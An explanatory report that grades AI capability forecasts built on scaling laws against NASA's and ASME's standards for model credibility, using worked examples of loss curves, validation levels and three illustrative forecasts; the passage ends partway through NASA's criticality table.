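# Judging AI capability forecasts by the credibility standards of NASA and ASME

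## What capability forecasts predict and why their credibility matters

A capability forecast is a quantitative prediction of what an artificial intelligence (AI) system will be able to do, made before anyone has trained or tested the system. Developers of large language models, the networks behind chatbots and coding assistants, make these forecasts by training a series of small systems, fitting an equation to the results, and applying it to the size they plan to build. Outside forecasters more often draw a trend line through the scores of systems already released.

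Engineers in older fields face a similar problem when they rely on a calculation about something they cannot yet test, and NASA and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) have written standards for deciding how far to trust such calculations. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) grew out of the inquiries that followed the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. ASME's *Assessing Credibility of Computational Modeling through Verification and Validation* (2018) covers medical devices. Neither standard is about AI forecasts, but an equation fitted to training runs counts as a model under NASA's definition, which includes any description or representation of a system or process. The handbook that accompanies the standard (NASA, 2026) lists regression models from empirical data among its examples.

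"Model" has two meanings here that often conflict. In machine learning, a model is the trained network. In the engineering standards, it is a calculation that represents something real, called the "real-world system". Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) use both senses in one sentence of *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, where they "model the final pre-training loss" as a function of "the number of model parameters". *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) distinguishes the "base" system, which does the task, from the "alt" system, which predicts how well the base system will do it. From here on, this report uses *AI system* for the trained network and *forecasting model* for the equation or trend that produces the forecast.

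### Compute, parameters, tokens and loss

A language AI system is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Training adjusts the numbers inside the function, called parameters, to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next in the training text. Hoffmann and colleagues' 2022 system, Chinchilla, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

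Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Researchers usually approximate it as C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The factor of 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token: one multiplication and one addition in the forward pass, and twice as many operations in the backward pass, which works out the corrections. For Chinchilla, the formula gives about 5.9 × 10²³ operations.

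Loss measures how badly the system predicts the next token in a text. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the system gave to the token that actually followed, averaged over all the tokens in the text. With natural logarithms, a loss of 2.4 corresponds to a typical probability of about 9% on the right token, and a loss of 2.1 to about 12%.

### The basic scaling law

A scaling law is a fitted equation relating an AI system's loss or test score to compute, parameters or data. The usual form, from Hoffmann and colleagues, is

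$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text, since nobody can predict the next word of a document with certainty. The second term is the loss added by the network's finite size, and the third is the loss added by training on a finite amount of text. The exponents α and β set how fast these two terms shrink as N and D grow.

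Hoffmann and colleagues estimated all five constants from data on more than 400 systems they trained, obtaining E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still gives the same A, B and exponents, although *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, disputes the values of E and β.

An example with invented constants shows how a forecast works. Suppose a developer has fitted E = 1.8, A = 300, B = 900 and α = β = 1/3, so multiplying N or D by eight halves the matching penalty. The developer has trained two pilot systems and plans a third.

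| Run (invented figures) | Parameters N | Tokens D | Compute 6ND | Penalty from N | Penalty from D | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small pilot | 125 million | 3.375 billion | 2.5 × 10¹⁸ | 0.60 | 0.60 | 3.00 |
| Large pilot | 1 billion | 27 billion | 1.6 × 10²⁰ | 0.30 | 0.30 | 2.40 |
| Planned run | 8 billion | 216 billion | 1.0 × 10²² | 0.15 | 0.15 | 2.10 (forecast) |

The forecast is 2.10. Each step costs 64 times as much compute and buys half the improvement of the step before.

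A different equation fits the same two pilots equally well. If the floor is 1.6 instead of 1.8, both exponents are about 0.27, and A and B are chosen to suit, the curve still passes through 3.00 and 2.40, but the forecast for the planned run drops to 2.06. One further 64-fold step widens the gap, with the new curve giving 1.86 and the original 1.95. Real developers train many more than two pilots, which narrows the choice of curves. They also need to vary the ratio of tokens to parameters. Every run in the invented ladder (a series of runs of increasing size made with one recipe) has 27 tokens per parameter, and no amount of such data would separate the penalty from N from the penalty from D.

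### From loss to ability

Most people outside a training team want to know what an AI system will be able to do, not what its loss will be. Forecasting this from compute means predicting loss from compute, then benchmark scores from loss, then real-world ability from benchmark scores. Each prediction has its own evidence and can go wrong in its own ways.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule. To predict a score from loss, forecasters often fit a logistic curve, an S-shape that starts near the score for guessing, climbs steeply over some range as loss falls, and then levels off. In the invented example, the benchmark is a four-option multiple-choice test, so guessing earns 25%, and the curve climbs to 95% with its midpoint at a loss of 2.10 and a steepness of 10. The two pilots would then score 25% and 28%. The planned run would score 60% if its loss came out at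 2.10 and 67% if it came out at 2.06. A difference of 0.04 in loss, small enough to pass for a good forecast at the first link, therefore becomes a difference of seven percentage points in the score. Both pilots also sit on the flat bottom of the curve, so they provide very little information about where it will rise.

The S-curve may also be the wrong shape. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* that as systems grow, some tasks improve steadily, some stall, and some get worse. They add that averaging the loss over all tokens discards information, since two AI systems can have the same average loss but quite different patterns of error. When they compared methods of predicting scores, they gave the logistic curves the true loss at each point rather than a forecast, because forecasting the loss first "introduces a second source of error". That was fair for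 their comparison, but a developer planning a run does not yet have a true loss to put in.

The last link is harder to express as a formula. In one example from *Predictable Artificial Intelligence*, a company wants to predict the accuracy of a language system it has yet to train, and the inputs are compute, tokens and parameters. In another, a software firm wants to predict how many working hours a new AI assistant will save over six months, and the inputs are the tasks, the details of the assistant and the profiles of its users. The basic scaling law has no term for the users or the tasks. Dangerous abilities present the same problem, because whether a system makes a novice capable of serious harm depends partly on the novice, the available tools and the safeguards in place.

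### Fitting, held-out tests and extrapolation

An equation with five free constants will usually fit the data that produced it closely, so a close fit is weak evidence that it will predict the next run. A held-out test is more informative. The forecaster fits the equation to some of the results and compares its predictions with the rest. *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) keeps the largest size of AI system out of the fit for this purpose, and *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) reports the quality of each fit separately for the runs that went into it and for several sets that did not. The two kinds of score can differ. Hoffmann and colleagues found that when one setting in their fitting procedure was too large, the equation followed the small runs too closely and predicted larger held-out runs poorly.

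The position of the held-out points also matters. Nearly every capability forecast of interest extrapolates to a run larger than any pilot, rather than interpolating between two pilot sizes. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) explains that uncertainty about the exponent makes the loss uncertain in proportion to the logarithm of the distance from the pilot runs, even before counting changes in data or training method that might alter the curve.

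Hoffmann and colleagues provide an example of how estimates can diverge when extrapolated. They used three methods to estimate how many tokens a system of a given size should train on to make the best use of compute. Their appendix lists results from two of these methods, which draw on overlapping data. For a system of 1 billion parameters, well inside the range of their runs, one method recommends 20.0 billion tokens and the other 27.1 billion, about a third more. For 10 trillion parameters, several hundred times larger than their biggest runs, the first recommends 292 trillion and the second 1,425.5 trillion, nearly five times as many.

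Their test of the advice was also an extrapolation. They trained Chinchilla with the same compute budget as an earlier system, Gopher. That budget was nearly 200 times the largest of the nine budgets in one of their analyses. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks with a quarter of the parameters. This is decent support for their claim about how to divide compute between parameters and text, but it only tests which of two systems performs better. Testing a forecast of the loss itself requires comparing the predicted loss with the measured loss.

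### Verification, validation and uncertainty on a bridge

The engineering standards have their own terms for these checks, and those terms are easier to explain with a bridge than with a neural network. Suppose an engineer writes a program to calculate how far a road bridge sags under a heavy lorry.

*Verification* means checking whether the program solves its equations correctly. The engineer runs it on a simple beam for which a textbook gives the exact answer. If the program gives a different answer, the engineer knows it contains a mistake without having to visit the bridge.

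*Validation* is checking how well the output matches reality for the intended use, so someone has to drive lorries onto the bridge and measure the sag. Suppose the program predicts 6, 12 and 18 millimetres for lorries of 10, 20 and 30 tonnes, and the gauges agree. That validates the program for sag but provides very little evidence about how the bridge will sway in a high wind. NASA's definition reflects this by judging accuracy "from the perspective of the intended uses". If the engineer had first adjusted the stiffness of the steel in the program until the output matched those three readings, that would be *calibration*, and validation would need new readings.

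*Uncertainty quantification* means identifying the sources of error and stating the range of outputs they could produce. The steel may be a little softer than its specification and the weighbridge slightly inaccurate, so the answer for the 20-tonne lorry might be 11 to 13 millimetres. The *domain of validation* is the range of conditions over which the output has agreed well with measurements, here 10 to 30 tonnes. A 90-tonne transformer on a trailer lies outside it. The program will still print a number for the transformer, even if that weight would bend the steel permanently and the equations would no longer apply.

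For a scaling law, verification mostly means checking whether the fitting software found the best constants. A search can stop at constants that fit better than nearby values but worse than others farther away. The procedure of Hoffmann and colleagues, which *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) calls widely used, reduces this risk by starting the search from every point on a grid (4,500 points, going by the values they list) and keeping the best result. NASA also distinguishes uncertainty due to variation in the thing being modelled from uncertainty due to ignorance. Two training runs that differ only in their random starting values end at slightly different losses, which is variation. Doubt about whether the equation has the right form is ignorance, and a forecaster can easily leave it out. Zhao and Ren, for example, note that the error band around their extrapolated curve assumes the power law and the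 floor are correct.

The comparison with the bridge is weaker for validation, because an engineer can load the bridge itself, whereas a forecaster cannot measure an AI system that does not exist yet. The evidence has to come from smaller or earlier systems, which NASA allows. NASA calls whatever the output is compared with the *referent*. This may be a similar system, in which case one also has to consider how similar the two are. ASME's *An Emerging Regulatory Framework for Medical Device Simulation* describes a similar concern with applicability, which is how relevant the evidence is to the intended use. NASA also accepts that people will extrapolate beyond the domain of validation, which capability forecasts can seldom avoid.

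### Why a safety case might rest on a forecast

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It breaks that claim into smaller ones and supports each with evidence. For an AI system that already exists, evidence about dangerous abilities can come from tests, and a forecast adds little where such tests are available.

Before training a system, a developer has to decide whether to start the run, how heavily to guard the resulting parameters against theft, and what precautions staff should take with the system during training. Hoffmann and colleagues note that it is usually feasible to train a large system only once, which is why they wanted an equation. NASA gives much the same reason for relying on models. Commercial aviation can reduce its risks with hours of flight testing, but many spacecraft are one of a kind and get few chances to fly. A developer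 who argues before training that the next system will stay below some threshold of danger, and that ordinary precautions will therefore be enough, is basing that part of the safety case on a forecast, even if it isn't called one.

Under ASME's general rule, a model needs more credibility when a decision relies on it more heavily and when the consequences of a wrong decision are worse. A slightly wasteful training run is a much less serious mistake than a lightly guarded dangerous system. Three example forecasts cover that range. Forecast A predicts the loss of a developer's next run, and Forecast B predicts the benchmark score of the same run. Forecast C predicts that the next frontier system, one at the leading edge of the field, will stay below a danger threshold. The grades in later sections show which credibility criteria such forecasts can meet and which they fail. They apply the published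 criteria to a subject that NASA and ASME did not write them for, and neither body has endorsed the grades.

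## How the NASA and ASME standards judge a model

NASA and ASME both start from the decision that a calculation will inform. NASA then grades the calculation on eleven factors and gives the grades to whoever makes the decision. ASME has modellers state in advance how much evidence the decision calls for, collect it, and then judge whether they have enough.

### From the Columbia inquiries to a disputed standard

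The space shuttle Columbia broke up on re-entry in February 2003, after foam insulation had struck its left wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's recommendations included that NASA develop and validate computer models of debris damage to the shuttle's heat shield, and set damage thresholds for ordering an inspection or repair in orbit. A NASA team then worked out what the board's findings meant for the rest of the agency. Its report, *A Renewed Commitment to Excellence* (2004), led to the demand for a single standard for how NASA develops, documents and operates its models. Work on the standard started in May 2005, NASA's Chief Engineer issued an interim version in December 2006, and the permanent version came out in July 2008 (Zang, 2010, *The NASA Standard for Models and Simulations*).

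Zang, who worked at NASA's Langley Research Center, also quotes the Return-to-Flight Task Group, which found that NASA had designed five classes of models largely without considering how uncertainty in one would compound the uncertainty in the next. The group thought NASA needed to examine the end-to-end result as well as check each class separately. Much the same criticism applies to a capability forecast that predicts loss from compute and then a benchmark score from loss, because a small error in the loss can become a large one in the score.

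In 2008, NASA asked its ten centers whether they agreed to the standard, and they split five to five. The main objections were that the scope was unclear, that the documentation was a burden, and that NASA should offer guidance instead of requirements. Some people also opposed having any scale for grading credibility. The Chief Engineer would not give up the scale, and NASA issued the standard without making it mandatory.

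Zang reports that Lockheed Martin estimated that complying with the standard would add 1% to the cost of its modelling projects, but the company already held the top rating on a widely used scale of process maturity. Compliance would probably add much more than 1% to the costs of a forecaster with a spreadsheet and few records. Zang also reports that NASA's centers were quite willing to impose the standard on contractors but very reluctant to follow it in their own work.

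### Eleven factors in two assessments

The 2008 scale had eight factors and a single assessment, which NASA split in two in the 2024 revision. A *capability assessment* covers how a team built the model, and the team must complete it before release. A *results assessment* covers one particular use. NASA separated them because some teams only build models and others only use them. Work on scaling laws is often divided the same way. One group fits an equation to its training runs and publishes the constants, and another group, which may be less careful, uses the equation to predict the loss from the size of a planned run.

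The capability assessment has five factors. One of them, *data pedigree*, is the record of where the model's data came from and how they were processed. For a scaling law, the data are the parameter counts, token counts and final losses of the pilot runs. Level 1 requires informal records for some of the data. Level 2 requires formal documentation for most of the data and at least an estimate of the uncertainties. Levels 3 and 4 require records for all the data, traceable to a sufficiently representative stand-in for the real-world system at level 3 and to the system itself at level 4. A forecaster who reads losses off someone else's graph has a weaker data pedigree than one who has the training logs.

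*Verification* has two parts. Code verification checks that the software does what its designers intended. Solution verification checks a particular answer for typing mistakes and numerical errors, such as those caused by a search that stopped before it reached the best constants. The levels rise from informal checks of some features (1) to documented (2), rigorous (3) and reliable (4) checks of every component. Graders have considerable discretion in deciding what counts as "rigorous" or "reliable".

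The third factor is *validation*, the comparison with reality, and its levels appear in the table below. The fourth is *technical review*. A favourable informal review by colleagues earns level 1, and a formal internal review earns level 2. Level 3 requires independent reviewers who look at all the other capability factors. At level 4, they also regrade those factors and reproduce the outcomes themselves. Academic peer review falls short of level 4, and arguably of level 3, because referees are independent but seldom repeat a fit and hardly ever ask about version control.

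The fifth factor, *process and product management*, covers who is responsible for what, whether the team has written down its requirements, and how it controls versions. Informal documents are enough for level 1. At level 4, the team measures its own performance, partly through user feedback, and uses the results to improve its work.

The results assessment has six factors. *Use assessment* compares the proposed use with the uses the developers declared permissible. *Input pedigree* applies the data-pedigree levels to the model's inputs at the time of use. A developer knows the planned parameter and token counts for its own next run, but has to guess them for a rival's next system. *Uncertainty characterization* covers the error range on the output.

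*Results robustness* is how thoroughly the forecaster knows which inputs and constants the answer depends on. NASA gives rough percentages: knowing the sensitivity to under 20% of the variables and parameters counts as "few" (level 2), 20 to 50% as "many" (level 3), and more than half as "most" (level 4). The basic scaling law has five constants and two inputs, so one of the seven would be "few" and four would be "most". Levels 3 and 4 also require results for combinations, because changes that are obvious separately can be hidden when made together. In the invented ladder, lowering the floor E by 0.2 on its own lowers every predicted loss by 0.2, and the mistake would be obvious at once from the pilots. Lowering E while adjusting the other constants to compensate leaves the predicted losses for the pilots unchanged but still changes the forecast.

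The other two factors, technical review and process management, cover how the model is used, just as the earlier factors with the same names cover how it is built. The qualifications of the people involved were a graded factor in 2008. They no longer are, but NASA still requires analysts to report them to the decision maker.

### The levels for validation, use and uncertainty

Validation, use assessment and uncertainty bear most directly on whether a forecast deserves belief. The table condenses NASA's definitions.

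| Level | Validation | Use assessment | Uncertainty characterization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Results agree with measurements on the real-world system in its operating environment, across its whole range of operation and for all outputs | The use lies within the domain of validation and is nearly identical to earlier uses | Statistical analysis of uncertainty in all outputs, after rigorous and validated propagation of all known sources |
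| 3 | Results agree with measurements on the real-world system in a representative environment, across a significant part of its range and for all important outputs | The use lies within the domain of verification and differs in minor ways from earlier uses | Numerical estimates for most outputs, after propagation of all known sources |
| 2 | Results agree with measurements on a representative system, at points within the real system's range and for at least some important outputs | The use lies within the model's limits and differs moderately from earlier uses | Numbers for most sources, correctly classified as variation or ignorance, with simplified propagation to the output |
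| 1 | Conceptual validation only: a clear problem statement and a conceptual model that addresses it | The model's type, purpose, assumptions and outputs suit the use, but this is the first use or a large departure from earlier ones | A description in words of the sources of input uncertainty, with no propagation |
| 0 | Insufficient evidence | Insufficient evidence | Insufficient evidence |

For levels 2 to 4 of validation, NASA also accepts agreement with a more detailed model that has itself earned the level in question.

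The validation grade depends heavily on how the grader defines the real-world system. If it is one AI system that nobody has trained yet, no measurements of it can exist, and a forecast can earn level 2 at most. But NASA lets the definition range from one specific system to a whole class of systems, depending on the intended use. A developer might define the class as all systems trained with its current recipe. Its completed runs would then count as measurements of the real-world system, and the forecast could earn level 3 if those runs span enough of the range. This broad definition becomes harder to defend once the recipe changes. The grader therefore has to define the real-world system before assigning a level, because the same evidence could otherwise earn either grade.

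The project decides beforehand what counts as agreement, but NASA's minimum is that the uncertainty intervals around the prediction and the measurement overlap. Suppose a developer predicts a loss of 2.10 ± 0.03 and then measures 2.14 ± 0.005. The intervals run from 2.07 to 2.13 and from 2.135 to 2.145, so the comparison fails. A prediction of 2.10 ± 0.10 would have passed. Because this test alone favors vague forecasts, a sensible criterion also limits how wide the predicted interval may be. NASA asks projects to record acceptance criteria for uncertainty as well as for validation.

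The most important condition in use assessment is that a level 4 use must fall within the domain of validation. A forecast for a training run larger than any in the validation data falls outside that domain, so it cannot reach level 4, however often people have used the equation before. It may still qualify for a lower level, since the domain of verification and the model's limits can extend further. NASA allows such uses if a warning accompanies the results.

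Engineers found uncertainty characterization the hardest factor. Zang reports that the requirement to state uncertainty worried both NASA's centers and its contractors. The 2008 standard let engineers state that they had no estimate, and the current one still does, but they were most reluctant to write that down, and it scores 0. The upper levels cover all *known* sources of uncertainty, so a forecaster who never considers that the equation might have the wrong form doesn't have to account for that uncertainty. NASA partly addresses this gap by recommending that analysts record the significant effects they left out.

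### No partial credit and no total score

Under NASA's standard, a model reaches a level only if it meets all of that level's conditions. For example, if a forecasting model's developer has traced every pilot run but estimated none of the uncertainties, the model stays at level 1 for data pedigree, because level 2 requires those estimates.

For validation, a model must also meet the conditions for level 1 before it can score any higher, so conceptual validation comes before empirical validation. Read literally, this rule gives a 0 to a forecaster who correctly predicts the losses of three new runs but never wrote down what the equation was for or what it assumed.

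This raises a difficulty for any fitted curve. Conceptual validation of a bridge program is straightforward because the engineer can point to the equations for bending steel, but a scaling law has no equally settled explanation. NASA's text better supports a lenient reading that lets forecasts based on scaling laws earn level 1, though a strict grader might refuse it to all of them. The text defines a conceptual model as the collection of abstractions, assumptions and descriptions that represent the real system, and lists empirical models among the things it may consist of. On this reading, a forecaster can earn level 1 by stating the intended use, the form of the equation and the conditions under which it should hold, such as an unchanged recipe and the same kind of training text. The assumptions also have to be right for the problem, so a forecaster who assumes an unchanged recipe for a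 run that will use a new one has not met the condition.

NASA also tells graders not to combine the factors or compare them with one another, because they are largely independent. For example, a forecasting model with level 4 on ten factors and 0 on validation would average 3.6 out of 4, even though nobody had checked it against reality. NASA's illustrations use bar charts and radar plots that show each factor separately, next to the project's target level for that factor.

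Each project, rather than NASA, sets the levels its model should reach, considering how much the decision depends on the model and how bad a mistake would be. The project reports any gap between those levels and the ones the model reached. The decision-maker receives the best estimate, its uncertainty, both assessments, any warnings and an account of the risks. NASA also recommends including dissenting technical opinions.

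This arrangement relies on an official called the Technical Authority, who approves the acceptance criteria and is a check on the project's managers. An AI developer that sets its own thresholds and grades its own forecast follows the same steps as NASA but lacks that check.

### The ASME procedure

ASME published its standard ten years after NASA's first edition and adapted several of NASA's concepts, as NASA (2026) notes. The standard's best-documented use is at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. FDA's guidance for manufacturers, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023), builds on the ASME standard and adds much of the practical detail. In a webinar on the guidance, FDA scientist Pathmanathan (2024) presents it as nine steps.

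The manufacturer begins with the *question of interest*, which must be about the real world rather than the model. Pathmanathan's example of a good question is whether a metal implant will resist fatigue fracture under the worst radial loads it is likely to undergo. For a capability forecast, the question might be whether the planned run will score above the level on a hacking benchmark at which the developer's own policy calls for tighter security. "Is the device safe?" and "Will the next system be dangerous?" are both too broad.

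The second step defines the *context of use*, which covers what the model represents, how its outputs help to answer the question, and what other evidence will count. The implant manufacturer combines the computed stresses with laboratory fatigue tests. An AI developer might combine a forecast with tests on the AI system at several points during training, or rely on the forecast alone. The equation is the same in both cases, but the context of use differs, and so does the amount of credibility required. The third step assesses that requirement as *model risk*, which combines the model's influence on the decision with the consequence of a wrong decision.

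The manufacturer then picks the relevant *credibility factors* and writes a *gradation* for each, which is a short list of levels in order of increasing rigour. One factor is the number of test samples used for validation. In the FDA example, level (a) is a single sample, (b) is several samples but too few to be statistically relevant, and (c) is a statistically relevant number. The manufacturer chooses a target level for each factor according to the model risk, so a medium risk could justify (b). For a scaling law, the samples would be held-out training runs, and most developers can afford only one at the largest size.

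These gradations are the main practical difference from NASA's scheme. NASA fixes the five levels for everybody, whereas the ASME approach lets users define their own gradations for each factor. That suits a manufacturer with an unusual device, but it makes a (b) from one company hard to compare with a (b) from another. NASA's fixed levels are therefore better for comparing capability forecasts made by different people, with the ASME factors as a checklist of what to examine.

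The ASME procedure ends with a judgment of *adequacy*, and FDA asks the manufacturer for two. Before collecting evidence, the manufacturer explains why the planned work would be enough if it turned out as expected, and FDA recommends discussing the plan with the agency at that point. Afterwards, the manufacturer judges whether the evidence obtained supports the use, considering factors such as the model's limitations and how close its predictions come to the safety threshold. This distance matters a good deal for forecasts. If the threshold is 80%, an error of five percentage points is tolerable when the predicted score is 30%, but not when it is 78%.

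Setting goals in advance makes it harder to change them once the results are in. FDA still lets a manufacturer that misses a goal argue that the results are adequate, but in a device submission a regulator reads that argument. When a developer makes the same argument to itself about its own forecast, no regulator reads it, so it should get less deference.

### The thirteen credibility factors

ASME lists thirteen factors for judging a model, grouped under verification, validation and applicability. The right-hand column of this table is an interpretation, because ASME did not write the factors for capability forecasts.

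| Group | ASME factor | Nearest equivalent in a capability forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Code verification | Software quality assurance | Testing and version control of the fitting code |
| Code verification | Numerical code verification | Recovery of known constants from artificial data |
| Calculation verification | Discretization error | Usually none, since the equation has no grid or time step |
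| Calculation verification | Numerical solver error | Failure of the search to find the best constants |
| Calculation verification | Use error | Mislabelled runs, wrong units, miscounted parameters |
| Validation: computational model | Model form | Choice of equation |
| Validation: computational model | Model inputs | Parameters, tokens and fitted constants, with their uncertainty |
| Validation: comparator | Test samples | Number and variety of held-out runs |
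| Validation: comparator | Test conditions | Training recipe and evaluation settings of the held-out runs |
| Validation: assessment | Equivalency of input parameters | Same compute, data and counting rules on both sides of the comparison |
| Validation: assessment | Output comparison | Gap between predicted and measured values |
| Applicability | Relevance of the quantities of interest | Match between the predicted number and the one on which the decision turns |
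| Applicability | Relevance of the validation activities to the context of use | Resemblance between the held-out runs and the planned run |

Most of the table carries over easily to AI capability forecasts. The exception is discretization error, which arises when a computer divides a solid object or a stretch of time into small pieces. Calculating a forecast from a formula with five constants doesn't involve this step.

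The two applicability factors are especially useful for capability forecasts, because a forecast can do well on every factor listed above them and still be of little help. For example, a developer might have a scaling law that predicts the loss of held-out runs to within 0.01, and want to know whether its next system will be able to break into computer networks. The output comparison would be excellent, but the decision depends on hacking ability, so the developer would need separate evidence of how loss relates to it. NASA's use assessment partly addresses this problem by comparing the type of result needed with the type the model produces, but ASME makes the mismatch harder to overlook by listing it as a separate factor.

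Pathmanathan also notes that ASME implicitly assumes validation will consist of planned, well-controlled bench tests, in which an engineer measures a device in the laboratory. A training ladder that a developer runs for validation resembles a bench test, because the developer chooses the sizes and holds the recipe fixed. Nobody controls what varies between systems that different companies have released, so a collection of their scores does not resemble a bench test. FDA extended the ASME framework partly to accommodate other kinds of evidence.

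### Calibration evidence and validation evidence

The FDA guidance sorts credibility evidence into eight categories, which Pathmanathan lists:

1. results of code verification
2. calibration evidence
3. validation against bench tests
4. validation against animal or clinical data from living subjects
5. validation of a set of simulated patients against data from a real population
6. emergent behaviour, meaning realistic behaviour that nobody built into the model
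7. evidence that the model's equations and assumptions are plausible
8. checks of numerical error and uncertainty under the actual conditions of use

The order is not a ranking, and FDA leaves manufacturers free to add categories.

For forecasts, the most important distinction is between the second category, calibration, and the three validation categories that follow it. According to FDA's webinar on the guidance (2024), validation requires data independent of the data that went into the model, as in the bridge example. Good calibration can lend a model some support, often as a complement to validation, but the manufacturer has to label it as calibration.

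Much of the evidence that accompanies a scaling law is therefore calibration, including any plot of a curve running through the losses used to fit it. A held-out run is validation evidence as long as the forecaster doesn't use it to fit or choose the model. If a forecaster fits six equations to the small runs, checks each against one large run, and publishes the equation that came closest, the forecaster has used the large run to choose the model. NASA's definition of calibration covers adjustments to modelling parameters as well as numerical ones, and choosing the form of an equation by its agreement with a run is hard to distinguish from that. The forecaster would need another expensive large run to have any validation evidence.

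### Whether the standards cover an empirical forecast

A scaling law is an empirical equation. People use it because it has fitted earlier training runs, and nobody derived its constants from a theory of how networks learn. The two standards differ on whether they cover equations of this sort.

ASME wrote its standard for physics-based models of medical devices. FDA's guidance covers models built from first principles, such as the laws of motion, and FDA states that it does not apply to standalone machine learning or AI-based models. FDA's webinar also excludes statistical and other data-driven models. A capability forecast that is an equation with five fitted constants would hardly count as AI, but it is excluded as a statistical model with no physics in it. Hybrid models are in scope only for their first-principles parts, and a scaling law has none. Applying the ASME factors to capability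 forecasts is therefore an analogy. It is reasonable for questions about test samples or relevance, which arise for any prediction, but it has no standing with ASME or FDA.

NASA's standard has a much broader scope. Its handbook describes the standard as relevant to all types of models, lists regressions from empirical data among the examples, and explains that "applicable" means relevant and appropriate, not compulsory. The system a model represents may be real, proposed or imagined, so the standard can apply to models of AI systems that nobody has trained yet. NASA wrote the standard mainly for the design and operation of its own systems, but encourages its use for other purposes. A capability forecast is therefore a kind of model that NASA expected the standard to cover, although NASA did not anticipate its use for AI capabilities.

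The latest revision of the handbook, which NASA approved in February 2026, adds guidance on AI used as a modelling tool, such as a neural network that replaces a slow simulation of airflow. The guidance does not directly address capability forecasts, where the AI system is the thing being predicted. But NASA holds that when an AI model predicts how a real system will respond, engineers can often evaluate it much like any other statistical model. They should look at the pedigree of the training data, the choices the model's builders made, and its performance on independent data. If a trained network can go through the NASA assessment, there is no obvious reason to exempt a simpler regression.

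Some of the handbook's advice on data applies directly to scaling laws. NASA asks for enough data to fit every parameter with the confidence the application needs, for data from abnormal as well as normal conditions, and for a check that the data are not "too clean". The two pilots in the invented ladder fail the first requirement, because two losses cannot determine five constants. A developer who leaves runs that became unstable out of the fit risks failing the other two.

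Other efforts deal with machine learning more directly. ASME has a subcommittee, VVUQ 70, on the verification, validation and uncertainty quantification of machine learning, and Kaizer has proposed a credibility framework for machine-learned models. *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (Jakeman et al., 2025) examines where established engineering practices are difficult to apply when a trained network learns or speeds up the simulation of a physical system, and offers recommendations for modellers. All three treat machine learning as the method of prediction, so they would be more useful to a forecaster who trains one network to predict another's scores than to one who fits a power law.

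NASA's standard is the sounder basis for grading because its levels are fixed and its scope clearly includes fitted equations. The ASME factors are best reserved for questions that the NASA levels leave vague, especially whether the forecast predicts the quantity that matters.

### Whether the standards grade process instead of accuracy

An obvious objection is that a forecaster could keep thorough records, hold formal reviews and control every version of the code and still be wrong, while someone who drew a trend line by hand could be right. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory raised a similar objection when the standard was new. Zang reports that they thought the factors on the credibility scale gave excellent coverage, but strongly wanted to review the numerical results instead of translating them into qualitative levels.

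NASA concedes much of the point. In the 2008 edition, which Zang quotes, it warned that the scale "does not purport to measure credibility". The scale assessed the results, and the rigour of the processes behind them, against factors that affect a person's judgment of credibility. In the 2024 edition, NASA likewise acknowledges that nobody can assess credibility directly. The scale is based on the premise that more rigorous work generally produces more credible results, all else being equal, including the estimated uncertainty. NASA offers this premise as a general rule, not a measured finding, and readers can treat it that way.

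The objection is stronger against some factors than others. Four of the eleven concern reviews and management, and a careful organisation can score well on those even if its equation is useless. But no forecasting model can get above level 1 on validation without agreeing with measurements. The ban on combining factors also means that good marks for management cannot compensate for a 0 on validation.

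More basically, a developer has to decide before it can compare the forecast with the finished AI system. It has only the accuracy on earlier runs, and somebody must judge whether that accuracy will carry over to the next one. The judgment depends on whether the earlier runs resemble the planned one (use), whether the records behind the fit are sound (pedigree), and whether the forecaster knows which assumptions the answer depends on (robustness). These process factors are the grounds for expecting past accuracy to continue.

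A single success can also leave faults in the underlying work undetected. For example, Chinchilla outperformed Gopher, but that result could not have revealed an error in Hoffmann and colleagues' estimate of the loss floor.

The levels omit information that the Jet Propulsion Laboratory's engineers were right to want. Two forecasting models can both reach level 2 on validation when one misses by 1% and the other by 10%, if their owners set different criteria for agreement. A report should therefore accompany each validation grade with the measured error, the criterion for agreement, and the date the forecaster chose that criterion.

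## What depends on the forecast and what a wrong one costs

An error of 0.04 in a predicted loss might not matter to a developer planning its budget, but it could matter a great deal if the prediction were used as evidence that a system was safe. Both standards set the required rigour according to the decision being made, so to rate a forecast, an assessor needs to know what it predicts, what someone will do because of it, and what other evidence that person has.

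### The three example forecasts

Forecast A predicts the final loss of a developer's next training run. The developer has trained a series of smaller models of increasing size with the same recipe and fitted a scaling law to the results. The developer uses the forecast to allocate compute, mainly by comparing the predicted losses for different splits of the budget between parameters and tokens. It also has training logs from several earlier large systems, whose recipes were similar but not identical.

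Forecast B predicts the benchmark score of the same run, using the same ladder and a curve that relates loss to score. The developer uses it to decide which dangerous-capability tests to prepare. Some of these tests take months to set up, so the developer has to choose before training ends, though it can revise the list after testing partly trained versions. The developer will screen the finished system whatever the forecast was, and will complete any further tests the screening shows are needed before releasing it.

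Forecast C is that the next frontier system will stay below a danger threshold. It extends a trend in system scores published by several companies. The developer uses the forecast in a safety case in place of dangerous-capability tests. The safety case supports the decisions to protect the parameters with ordinary security during training and to release the system with ordinary safeguards. All the ratings and grades that follow assume these details.

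### NASA's criticality matrix

NASA rates the consequence of a wrong decision in five classes, in an appendix offered as guidance. The table condenses three of NASA's nine rows. The other six cover hardware, equipment, facilities, operational status, performance and mission success.

| Class | People | Cost | Schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| I: Negligible | Inconsequential | No effect | No effect |
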